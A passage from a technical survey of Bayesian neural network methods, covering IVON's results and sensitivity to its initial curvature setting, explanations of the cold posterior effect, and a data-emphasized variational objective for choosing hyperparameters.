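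| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Dropout at test time | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| Five SGD networks, averaged | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |

Bayes by Backprop was no better than plain SGD, but both natural-gradient methods clearly were. A mean-field Gaussian can therefore do better than Bayes by Backprop did, so much of that method's weakness on this task comes from its optimisation. But good calibration does not require separate variances. Dropout used a single rate of 5% for the whole network and had the same ECE as IVON, though its NLL and accuracy were somewhat worse.

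The same networks also had to separate CIFAR-10 images from out-of-distribution photographs of house numbers. The chance that a network gave the house number the higher uncertainty was 89.2% for IVON, 87.0% for Bayes by Backprop and 86.7% for SGD. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits late in training, reached 88.9%. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, IVON did best under mild corruption, but SWAG was notably better under severe corruption.

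### ImageNet and GPT-2 from scratch

In their largest image experiment, Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, with about 26 million weights, on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. IVON sampled the weights once per training step, and all the methods took about 30 hours on eight GPUs.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
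| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

SGD is a more informative baseline than AdamW, because Shen and colleagues left one of AdamW's constants at its default and note that a larger value might have brought AdamW closer to SGD. IVON's accuracy is 0.8 points higher than SGD's, which varied by about half a point between runs. Most of that lead is present when the network predicts with the mean weights alone, so it comes from how IVON trains the means and not from averaging predictions. Shen and colleagues suspect that the variational objective led to flatter minima. The network used a less common type of normalisation layer because IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, the usual type in a ResNet.

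They then trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture on 49 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so lower is better.

| Model size | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

For the largest model, the difference is about 0.03 in NLL per token. Averaging the predictions of more than eight sampled networks improved perplexity further. These results show that variational training can work on networks of this size. They are less conclusive about which optimiser is better, because the AdamW settings came from earlier work, while Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings by a search on a smaller model.

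IVON also took longer to train than AdamW. Training time rose from 15.0 to 18.5 hours for the 125-million-parameter model and from 37.5 to 44.7 hours for the 355-million-parameter model, which also needed 17% more memory with IVON. Some of this overhead may come from unoptimised code, but sampling the weights always adds some computation.

### What the variances contribute

A network trained with IVON can make predictions either from its mean weights alone or by averaging over q. The means are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the variances. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 gave these results:

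| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

The mean weights alone are as accurate as those from SGD, but worse calibrated. Averaging predictions over q cuts ECE by 86% and moves NLL from the worst in the table to the best. All of IVON's calibration advantage on this task therefore comes from sampling weights at prediction time, which requires running the network 64 times. Temperature scaling might achieve part of the same improvement with a single run, but no baseline in the comparison uses it.

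Averaging does not always help. For a much smaller ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, averaging raised ECE from 0.020 at the mean weights to 0.060. The network's accuracy was only 51%, and averaging probably made its already well-calibrated predictions underconfident. For a small recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, averaging lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7% and raised NLL from 0.43 to 0.57.

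The variances could also improve the means during training, through the noise or the curvature-scaled steps. The optimiser AdaHessian also scales its steps by curvature but keeps no distribution over the weights. On CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network, it reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for SGD and 75.2% for IVON's mean weights. Curvature scaling alone is therefore unlikely to explain IVON's accuracy, although AdaHessian estimates the curvature differently.

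Shen and colleagues also used the variances to estimate test loss from the training data. For each training example, they multiplied the network's error by the variance of its prediction, which they computed from σ². The product approximates how much the prediction would have changed if training had left out that example, and the loss after this change estimates the loss on unseen data. On ImageNet, the estimate closely followed the true test loss throughout training. With variances built from AdamW's squared gradients, the estimate fell almost to zero. However, Shen and colleagues chose h₀ partly to make the estimate accurate, so the agreement is not due to learned curvature alone.

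These comparisons show that noise of about the right size improves predictions. They don't show that each weight needs its own variance, because none of them replaces IVON's separate variances with one shared value while keeping the means.

### Dependence on the initial curvature

The initial value h₀ is a single number for the whole network, and it has a large effect. Shen and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the starting standard deviation for each h₀, calculated with λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002.

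| h₀ | Initial σ | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 92.6% | 0.233 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

With the smallest h₀, the noise is so strong that the network learns nothing and gives all ten classes about the same probability, so its near-perfect ECE is meaningless. For h₀ between 0.1 and 5, the accuracy hardly changes, but the ECE at either end of that range is several times the best value and close to the 0.040 of plain SGD. Much of IVON's calibration advantage on this task thus depends on a good choice of h₀, a single global number.

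The slow running average explains much of this dependence on the starting value, which a learned variance should eventually lose. These runs made 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 50, or 200,000 steps. With β₂ = 0.99999, about 14% of the initial h (0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) remains at the end, ignoring the small correction in part 5.

For h₀ = 0.5, that leaves about 0.07 in every weight's h. A weight with no effect on the loss should return to the prior's standard deviation of 0.32, but it ends at 0.017, so its variance is about 340 times too small. Weights with curvatures well below 0.07 all end up with nearly the same variance. The GPT-2 runs had only 100,000 steps, so about 37% of the initial value remained. The variances in IVON's q therefore reflect both learned curvature and a shared noise level chosen in advance.

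The influence of h₀ would fade sooner with a smaller β₂, but Shen and colleagues warn that training can become unstable at 0.999 or 0.9999, because h then follows the noise in individual estimates. The best h₀ also varies between tasks. They used 0.5 for CIFAR, 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.001 for GPT-2.

The data weight λ is a second global setting. If it is too small, the noise is strong and training can become unstable. If it is too large, the variances shrink until q offers little benefit over a single network. Shen and colleagues kept λ close to N except when fine-tuning on very small datasets. The section on cold posteriors covers a 2026 temperature sweep in which IVON did poorly.

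### Divergence on an 83-weight network

The most negative result for IVON comes from a very small problem. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) fitted a network with 83 weights to 200 noisy points on a one-dimensional curve. Their method, DMA, passes Gaussian distributions forwards and backwards through the network and has no learning rate.

They first tuned IVON's learning rate, β₂ and δ on one dataset. Only 26 of 160 combinations brought the training NLL below 1.0 within 500 passes through the data. They then applied the best combination to 20 new datasets, each from a different true curve. IVON diverged on 14 of them, and on the other six its median NLL outside the range of the training points was 2.11. DMA never diverged, and its median over all 20 was 0.79.

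This is good evidence that settings tuned on one small problem may fail on another, but the conditions were unfavourable to IVON. The chosen β₂ was 0.9999, the highest value in the search, which Shen and colleagues describe as sometimes unstable. Each step used all 200 points, so 500 passes gave only 500 steps, and 95% of the initial h, h₀, remained at the end. The variances could hardly adapt unless the curvature estimates were extreme. This makes h₀ especially important, but the account of the test does not give its value.

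The same settings worked well on the tuning dataset when training ran for 2,000 passes, where IVON's NLL outside the training range was −0.40, better than DMA's 0.54. The test therefore shows that IVON can be fragile, but it is a poor guide to how IVON performs on networks with millions of weights and hundreds of thousands of training steps.

### Training results from 2026

Daheim and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original IVON paper, trained the 125-million-weight GPT-2 again in 2026. Perplexity was 18.0 with IVON and 18.4 with AdamW, a slightly larger gap than in the first experiment. But IVON, SGD and AdamW reached similar accuracy when the group repeated the ImageNet comparison with a ResNet-50. IVON's lead on ImageNet therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

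They mainly aimed to reduce the noise in IVON's gradients and curvature estimates. At intervals, they saved q and computed both quantities on a batch at least ten times the usual size. For each later minibatch, they measured how far its estimates at the saved q differed from those of the large batch, and subtracted a fraction of this difference from its new estimates. This correction lowered the GPT-2 perplexity to 17.4, but it required so many extra gradient computations that tripling IVON's batch size gave similar results with the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, the benefit also disappeared after accounting for the additional data.

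In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) compared IVON with a Laplace approximation that covers only the last layer's weights. They used a six-layer transformer that had to infer an arithmetic rule from worked examples in its input. On new rules with familiar inputs, both methods reached high accuracy after training on 256 or more rules. When the rules and inputs were both new, the Laplace networks generalised under a wider range of conditions, while IVON was competitive only with the largest shares of training data.

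The two methods agreed better on uncertainty. Model uncertainty fell sharply with both at the number of training rules where the networks began to generalise. A distribution over one layer was therefore enough to detect the change, and separate variances throughout the network had no clear advantage.

Training with privacy guarantees creates a different problem for IVON. Such training limits what a network reveals about any single example by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise to the average. IVON's curvature estimate multiplies that average by ε/σ, which would amplify the privacy noise about 170 times for a typical draw when σ is 0.006. Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, avoid this by estimating curvature as the squared minibatch gradient minus the known variance of the privacy noise. On CIFAR-10, their version was competitive with private forms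 of SGD and Adam under weak or moderate privacy requirements, but its performance degraded under strong ones. The squared minibatch gradient was also the least accurate curvature estimate in Shen and colleagues' tests without privacy noise, so the estimate itself may explain part of the degradation.

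## Cold posteriors: one temperature for all weights

IVON's calibration depended heavily on h₀, a single number that sets the initial noise level for the whole network. The temperature T of a cold posterior is also a single number, but it changes the posterior itself by narrowing the distribution of every weight. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues showed that two deep networks predicted much better at temperatures far below 1, and named this the cold posterior effect. They sampled from the posterior instead of fitting a variational q, so the mean-field assumption cannot have caused their result.

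### Sampling at different temperatures

The sampler simulates a particle moving through the space of weights. Its position is the current setting w, and it also has a momentum m. The height of the landscape is the energy

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

so the most probable weights lie in the valleys. Apart from a scaling factor for each layer, a step of size η is

m ← (1 − ηγ)m − η∇U(w) + √(2ηγT) R

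w ← w + ηm

where γ is the friction and R is fresh standard normal noise. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the procedure is ordinary SGD with momentum, which settles in a valley. At T = 1, with small steps and a long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Lower temperatures weaken the random kicks and keep the particle nearer the valley floor.

Wenzel and colleagues estimated the gradients from minibatches and lowered the step size from large to small in repeated cycles. They kept one network from the end of each cycle, when the simulation is most accurate. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 1,500 passes through the data gave 27 networks, whose predictions they averaged. Every weight had a standard normal prior.

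At T = 1, the average classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for one network trained by SGD. Accuracy and NLL both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1, and the average still beat SGD at T = 0.0001. For a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T also reduced ECE on both tasks.

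Researchers had been narrowing their posteriors for years without drawing much attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling papers that used temperatures of 1/5 or less, one of them because of a programming mistake. Variational papers had multiplied the KL term by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

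### Why T = 1 should be best

If the true weights come from the prior and the labels come from the assumed likelihood, no other use of the same data predicts better on average than the exact posterior at T = 1. A posterior at T = 0.1 counts every example ten times, so it is more concentrated than the data justify. If it still predicts better, something must be wrong with the likelihood, the prior or the approximation. A fault in the likelihood or the prior would be a problem for the whole field, because better approximations would only bring networks closer to a poor target.

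Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampler. They labeled synthetic data with small networks drawn from the prior, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average. Their sampler performed best at T = 1 and closely agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For the ResNet-20, they compared the momentum of each group of weights with its known distribution. Of the 132 groups, 2 fell outside the 99% range, about as many as chance would produce. The best temperature also stayed below 1 for every batch size from 32 to 256.

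These checks make a gross error unlikely, although the momentum test cannot detect regions that the sampler never visited. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, cite stronger evidence from Adlam and colleagues, who found the effect in Gaussian process regression. That model's posterior has an exact formula, so the effect can occur without approximation error. In that case, it occurred because the model assumed too much noise in the labels.

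### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained their ResNet-20 on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image, a common practice called data augmentation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the same code with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes each image's prediction depend on the others in its batch, with filter response normalisation, which does not.

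| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved results when the training data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, whichever normalisation the network used. Wenzel and colleagues' own test without augmentation or batch normalisation gave a less clear result, with accuracy rising slightly from 87.1% at T = 1 to 87.8% at T = 0.019 and NLL staying at 0.39.

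Izmailov and colleagues also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without minibatches. For CIFAR-10 they used a random 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, no augmentation, 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. The sampler reached 89.6% accuracy at T = 1, ahead of SGD at 83.4% and an ensemble of 50 SGD networks at 88.5%. This shows that T = 1 can work well on CIFAR-10, but they tried no other temperature there, so it may not be the best one. On IMDB they tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood, though colder posteriors had slightly better ECE.

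The best temperature may also depend on the test data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the T = 1 sampler fell to 70.9% accuracy, below the SGD ensemble's 77.0% and about the same as a single SGD network. In a smaller experiment on noisy MNIST digits, lowering the temperature to T = 0.001 closed a similar gap with SGD.

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, reject the intuitive explanation that augmentation creates more data and so should raise the data weight. A person labels the original image once, so the labels of its copies are not independent evidence. An image also has infinitely many possible rotations, so counting every copy would make the prior irrelevant.

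They agree, however, that the usual procedure has no valid likelihood. It averages the log-probability of the label over the copies. Suppose a network is almost certain that one copy shows a cat, but gives another copy a 12% chance of being a cat and an 88% chance of being a dog. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.35 for cat and almost 0 for dog, which do not add up to 1.

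Nabarro and colleagues built valid likelihoods by averaging either the probabilities or the network's output scores over the augmented copies before taking the logarithm. They computed the likelihood exactly for a fixed set of eight augmentations and used a tight bound for random ones. The cold posterior effect persisted in all but one of the four combinations, averaged scores with fixed augmentations, which gave the worst predictions.

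An invalid likelihood is therefore not the whole explanation. Nabarro and colleagues also argue that a model with augmentation is probably closer to the truth, because it predicts better. On that view, we can learn little from the absence of the effect in models without augmentation. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) explains the effect differently. It argues that tempering approximates the correct posterior, which accounts for the correlations between augmented copies, and matches it exactly in simplified settings. A temperature below 1 would then correct a known error in the likelihood.

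*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* concludes that the cold posterior effect nearly disappears in practice without data augmentation, including in Wenzel and colleagues' examples. Their IMDB network is an apparent exception because it never used augmentation, but at least part of its effect seems to depend on the sampler's settings. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% at T = 1, well above the original 82.0%.

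### Curated labels

Aitchison's 2020 theory assumes that S people label each image independently and that the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose label y is p(y | x, w)^S, so the log-likelihood of each image should count S times. This gives a tempered posterior with λ = SN, or a temperature of about 1/S.

For example, if each of three labellers has an 80% chance of calling a picture a cat and a 20% chance of calling it a dog, all three say cat with probability 0.512 and dog with probability 0.008. The remaining 0.48 is the chance that they disagree and discard the picture. Wenzel and colleagues object that probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to 1, and that assigning the remainder to an event that can never happen is not Bayesian. Under Aitchison's account, the remainder is the probability of a real event, disagreement among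 the labellers, although a full treatment would also have to model the discarded pictures.

Noci and colleagues found a cold posterior effect when they curated data artificially, but not in a real curated dataset. In practice, curators often accept some disagreement between labellers, which should produce a weaker effect than requiring unanimous labels. Curation can therefore cause cold posteriors, but there is little evidence that it does so on the standard benchmarks.

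Curation is one reason a model's assumed label noise can be too high. In regression, suppose the labels have a noise variance of 0.25 but the model uses 1. Each example then counts a quarter as much as it should, and setting λ = 4N restores the correct posterior. Classifiers usually have no separate setting for label noise, so a mismatch is harder to notice. Arbel and colleagues report that modelling this noise correctly reduces the cold posterior effect but does not remove it.

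### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues found that a standard normal prior over the weights implies implausible assumptions about images. Each ResNet-20 network they drew from the prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. The effect was present at every prior variance they tried. It also grew as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider, which is consistent with the prior mattering more as the number of weights rises.

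The prior enters the posterior once, while each example adds a likelihood term, so the prior has the most influence on small datasets. Noci and colleagues used this to test whether a bad prior or data curation explains the cold posterior effect. A bad prior should make the effect stronger on small random subsets of the data, whereas curation should leave the best temperature unchanged. Their results linked the effect strongly to the prior.

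Fortuin and colleagues (2022) looked for better priors. According to Noci and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved fully connected networks and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks they could remove the effect, but accuracy improved less. Priors with correlations between neighbouring weights in a filter improved convolutional networks more, but Nabarro and colleagues note that they made the effect larger. A smaller effect is therefore not a reliable sign of a better prior.

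Noci and colleagues produced the effect with curation, augmentation or a bad prior, each on its own, and they expect no single fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that these causes share a condition, since a wrong model produces the effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits. It also shows that a posterior with T below 1 is the ordinary Bayesian posterior of a model with a different likelihood and prior. Tuning T therefore means choosing among models, and it should help most where the posterior at T = 1 fits the training data poorly. Mean-field networks are obvious candidates because they readily prune units that would have improved the fit.

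### Seven inference methods

Most of this evidence comes from samplers that are too slow for routine use. Cheng and colleagues examined how faster methods respond to temperature. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation, so that its effects would not be confused with those of the inference method. They varied the temperature T from 1 to 0.0000001 and used it to scale both the likelihood and the prior.

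Two of the seven methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, fit a mean-field Gaussian. A third, a Laplace approximation, takes each weight's variance from the curvature around a trained network and treats the outputs as linear in the weights. The other four train several networks together. Two of these push the networks' weights apart and two push their predictions apart, so that the networks do not all find the same solution. The baseline was SGD with weight decay.

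| Method | Response to cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON | Strong improvement | Weakest on all three datasets |
| Laplace approximation | Often strong, but varied | Good NLL, poor ECE |
| Several networks, weights pushed apart | Little change | Strong, often level with SGD or better |
| Several networks, predictions pushed apart | Slight improvement | Strong, often level with SGD or better |

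Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiments with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors. The last three have heavier tails than the Gaussian, but none gave a consistent advantage, and the curves for different priors largely overlapped. Fortuin and colleagues had also found that the prior made little difference with mean-field inference, although it made more difference with sampling. An approximation may therefore hide differences that a more accurate posterior would reveal. Cheng and colleagues fixed the settings of each prior in advance, so their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a prior's width and none about priors designed for a particular architecture.

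For the mean-field methods, the temperature T, a single number for the whole network, mattered more than the shape of the prior. Cheng and colleagues suggest that lowering T offsets the excess predictive variance that mean-field inference can produce, as related work found in linear regression. They recommend choosing the inference method, then tuning T on validation data, then comparing simple priors.

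### Why IVON did poorly

Bayes by Backprop and IVON remained the weakest methods even at their best temperatures. This is unsurprising for Bayes by Backprop but surprising for IVON, which Shen and colleagues had found more accurate and better calibrated than SGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with λ close to N, which corresponds to T near 1.

Tuning is one possible reason. For each combination of dataset, prior and temperature, Cheng and colleagues tried 12 settings for IVON, combining two learning rates, three schedules and two batch sizes. They did not vary h₀ or β₂, the averaging rate for the curvature. In Shen and colleagues' tests, lowering h₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced accuracy by several points. IVON's initial variance is 1/(λ(h₀ + δ)), so a tenfold increase in λ would have almost exactly restored the initial noise level. An h₀ that is too small can therefore look like a strong cold posterior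 effect. This would not explain the CIFAR-10 result if Cheng and colleagues set h₀ to 0.5, the value Shen and colleagues recommend for that dataset.

Very low temperatures may also damage IVON's curvature estimate, which multiplies the gradient by ε/σ. Assuming that the temperature enters through λ, and with N = 50,000 and h + δ = 0.5, σ falls from 0.006 at T = 1 to 0.000002 at the lowest temperature in the study. For a gradient of 0.01 and a draw of ε = 1, the estimate then rises from 1.6 to 5,000. The estimates are still correct on average, but the noise would take far more steps to average out than a training run contains.

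Data augmentation is a less convincing explanation. Shen and colleagues' accuracies are typical of networks trained with augmentation, so it probably accounts for part of the difference in absolute accuracy between the two studies. But Cheng and colleagues omitted it for every method, so its absence does not explain why IVON ranked low. Augmentation also tends to strengthen the cold posterior effect, so omitting it should have made IVON less dependent on cooling.

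Cheng and colleagues selected settings by validation accuracy, which can favour overconfident networks and may have worsened some NLL and ECE scores. They attribute spikes in the Laplace results to this choice. Selecting by accuracy cannot explain why IVON was also among the least accurate methods.

Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest that the mean-field Gaussian itself is not the problem. Without augmentation and at T = 1, their mean-field ResNet-20 reached 86.5% on CIFAR-10, three points above SGD. They initialized the means from a trained SGD network and chose the initial variance on validation data. Cheng and colleagues' results are good evidence that mean-field methods do poorly with a modest search over the usual settings, but weaker evidence about what separate variances can achieve. Their results include no version with a shared variance.

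### KL warm-up

The simplest practical use of a global number is a temporary one called KL warm-up, or KL annealing, which multiplies the KL term by a factor that rises to one early in training.

Warm-up can prevent units from becoming inactive before they have learned anything. The 14-weight unit in the earlier example stayed active only if it improved the expected log-likelihood by more than 9.2. With the same distributions and a factor of 0.1, an improvement of 0.92 is enough. If the improvement has grown to more than 9.2 by the end of warm-up, the unit stays active. Hinton and van Camp's peptide network needed this kind of help to avoid a constant prediction, and so did Molchanov and colleagues' networks when they started from random weights.

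However, warm-up cannot keep a unit active if the standard objective is better without it. Trippe and Turner started q at the true weights, a better start than any warm-up schedule could provide, and units were still pruned. Warm-up also cannot correct a likelihood that assumes too much label noise, because the final posterior still has T = 1.

### A fixed data weight

A data weight that stays above N changes the final solution. It can correct for curated labels or overestimated noise, and it permanently lowers the improvement a unit needs to stay active. The KL multipliers in Wenzel and colleagues' survey correspond to data weights between 2N and 100,000N, so people choose the weight by validation rather than from a theory of the labels.

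The effect of raising λ depends on how the prior is treated. With a fixed prior, a larger λ gives a tempered posterior. In IVON, δ is normally fixed instead, so the prior precision λδ grows with λ. Raising λ then divides every variance by the same factor for a given set of curvatures, which gives a cold posterior.

Changing λ cannot add correlations to a mean-field q, and one value may not suit every purpose. In Zhang and Randrianarisoa's wide linear networks, the posterior mean and variance required data weights that grow at different rates. Trying each new value also requires another training run. Choosing λ by accuracy on familiar test data is risky, because it may favour a q so narrow that little uncertainty remains for unfamiliar inputs.

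### Rescaling variances after training

The variances can be rescaled without retraining by keeping the means fixed and multiplying every variance by the same number c, chosen to give the lowest NLL on validation data. This matches cooling to T = c exactly in linear regression with a Gaussian prior, but only approximately in a deep network, where cooling would also change the means.

Suppose a network classifies two pictures as cat or dog, and its mean weights give both a score of 2 in favour of cat. Weight noise adds a variance of 4 to the first score and 0.5 to the second. If the scores are roughly linear in the weights, c multiplies both variances, and a standard approximation gives these averaged probabilities of cat:

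| c | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean weights only) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Rescaling can correct an overall excess or shortage of noise while keeping the first picture more uncertain than the second. Temperature scaling gives both pictures the same probability because their scores are equal, but it can raise confidence as well as lower it. In this example, no value of c raises either probability above 0.88, so rescaling cannot help a network whose mean weights are already underconfident.

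IVON's published results cover only c = 0 and c = 1. Going from 0 to 1 improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but worsened it on TinyImageNet, so the best c varies between tasks. Rescaling leaves the ratios between the variances unchanged, even where they are wrong. It also cannot reactivate a unit that became inactive during training, because the means of its outgoing weights stay near zero at every value of c.

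## The data-emphasized objective: one variance for the whole network

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, give up separate variances altogether and use one shared variance for all D weights of a network. To make up for such a crude q, they multiply the data term by a large factor κ and maximise

κ × E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q ‖ p), with κ = D/N

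With κ = 1, the objective is the ELBO. With κ = D/N, the data weight λ equals D regardless of the number of examples. A ResNet-50 with a ten-class output layer has about 24 million weights, so with 1,000 training images, this κ counts each image as if it had appeared about 24,000 times.

This data-emphasized ELBO is designed for choosing hyperparameters, such as the prior variance, without holding back data for validation. Minimizing the training loss cannot be used to choose the prior variance, because the loss is always lowest when the prior is so wide that it puts no penalty on the weights. Maximizing the evidence p(data) can, because a wide prior gives little probability to any particular setting of the weights. The standard ELBO, a lower bound on the log evidence, is more practical to compute, but Harvey and colleagues found that maximizing it gives poor hyperparameters when D is much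 larger than N.

### How the data's precision is diluted

They analyse linear regression on D fixed, random cosine features of the input. The weights have a standard normal prior. The features are scaled so that their squares add up to about the same number, the signal variance σ_f², however many features there are. If the labels have noise variance σ_y², each example contributes a precision of σ_f²/σ_y² in total, spread over all D weights. N examples contribute N times as much, and a shared variance has to divide the total equally:

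shared precision = 1 + κ × (N σ_f²/σ_y²)/D

The 1 is the prior precision. With κ = 1 and N fixed, the second term vanishes as D grows, so the variance of q returns to the prior's. This is Lemma 1 in the paper. With κ = D/N, both N and D cancel and the precision is 1 + σ_f²/σ_y², so the variance stays below the prior's at any size, which is Lemma 2. Both lemmas hold the signal and noise variances fixed. For 20 examples, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the shared variance is:

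| Number of weights | κ = 1 | κ = D/N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1,024 | 0.34 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.0099 |

The factor D/N in effect divides the data's total precision by the number of examples instead of the number of weights, though the paper does not put it this way. Twenty examples can constrain at most twenty directions in the space of weights, and the total divided by 20 is the average precision the data supply along those directions. The shared variance of 0.0099 is therefore about right for the constrained directions. In all the others, the exact posterior keeps the prior variance of 1, so the shared variance is about a hundred times too small.

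The variance of a prediction is the shared variance times the sum of the squared features. That sum is nearly the same for every input, so q is about as confident far from the training data as it is near them. Harvey and colleagues fitted 20 noisy points on a sine curve with 1,024 features, and also learned the signal and noise variances. With the new objective, q matched the exact posterior well near the points but underestimated the variance far away.

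Separate variances would not prevent the collapse in this model. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, no weight can receive more than twice the average precision. With a million features, twice the average is at most 0.004, so every separate variance would also return to the prior variance. The dilution comes from treating the weights as independent, as it does in the wide mean-field networks that Coker and colleagues studied.

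Sharing does matter when the curvatures are uneven. Suppose 1,000 examples give a precision of 1,000 to each of 1,000 weights and none to the other 999,000. Separate variances are 0.001 for the first group and 1 for the second. A shared variance is 0.5 with κ = 1, which is far too noisy for the important weights. With κ = D/N it is 0.001, which suits the important weights but is a thousand times too small for the rest.

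### Why a large network barely learns

Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy was 28.6% with the standard objective, the ELBO, and 87.3% with the data-emphasized objective. The 28.6% solution had the higher ELBO over a range of prior variances, so the failure comes from the objective, not the optimiser. A tighter bound on the evidence, which averages over 50 draws of the weights, was also higher for the worse network.

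The standard objective allows this network to learn little, as a short calculation shows. If the prior is centred on the pre-trained weights, the best prior variance is σ² + m, where σ² is the variance of q and m is the average squared distance the means have moved from the pre-trained values. With that prior, each weight adds ½ log(1 + m/σ²) to the KL term.

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3 per image, or 2,300 in total. A q equal to a very narrow prior, with output weights near zero, achieves this with a KL of zero. The best q must do at least as well, so its KL cannot exceed 2,300, or about 0.0001 per weight. The typical distance a mean can move is then at most 1.4% of σ. Training can reduce the noise, but the distance the means can move shrinks with it.

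Setting κ = D/N multiplies the loss from guessing by 24,000. The limit on the KL rises to 2.3 per weight, regardless of the size of the network or dataset, and the means can move by up to 10σ.

### Image and text classifiers

The main experiments fine-tuned three image networks and BERT, a language model, on datasets of 100 to 120,000 examples. One baseline was grid search, which trains a network for every combination of settings and keeps the one with the best validation likelihood. Another was a Laplace method from Immer and colleagues (2021), which estimates the evidence from separate variances computed from squared gradients. The table shows accuracy and test NLL for priors centred on the pre-trained weights. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer convolutional network than ResNet-50.

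| Network and data | Grid search | Laplace, separate variances | κ = D/N, one variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 88.7%, 0.40 | 72.0%, 1.18 | 88.5%, 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 97.3%, 0.09 | 94.1%, 0.18 | 96.8%, 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 94.1%, 0.22 | 88.7%, 0.40 | 94.5%, 0.23 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 510 flower images | 88.7%, 0.54 | 79.2%, 2.88 | 88.0%, 0.58 |
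| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 370 pet images | 89.1%, 0.38 | 90.3%, 0.43 | 90.7%, 0.32 |

On 400 news articles in four topics, BERT reached 87.8% with the new objective, 85.1% with grid search and 84.2% with the Laplace method. (The paper's NLL figures for the news data are too low to be averages per example. A wrong label costs at least 0.69, so the 6.6% error rate of grid search on the full dataset implies an NLL of at least 0.046, but the paper gives 0.02.)

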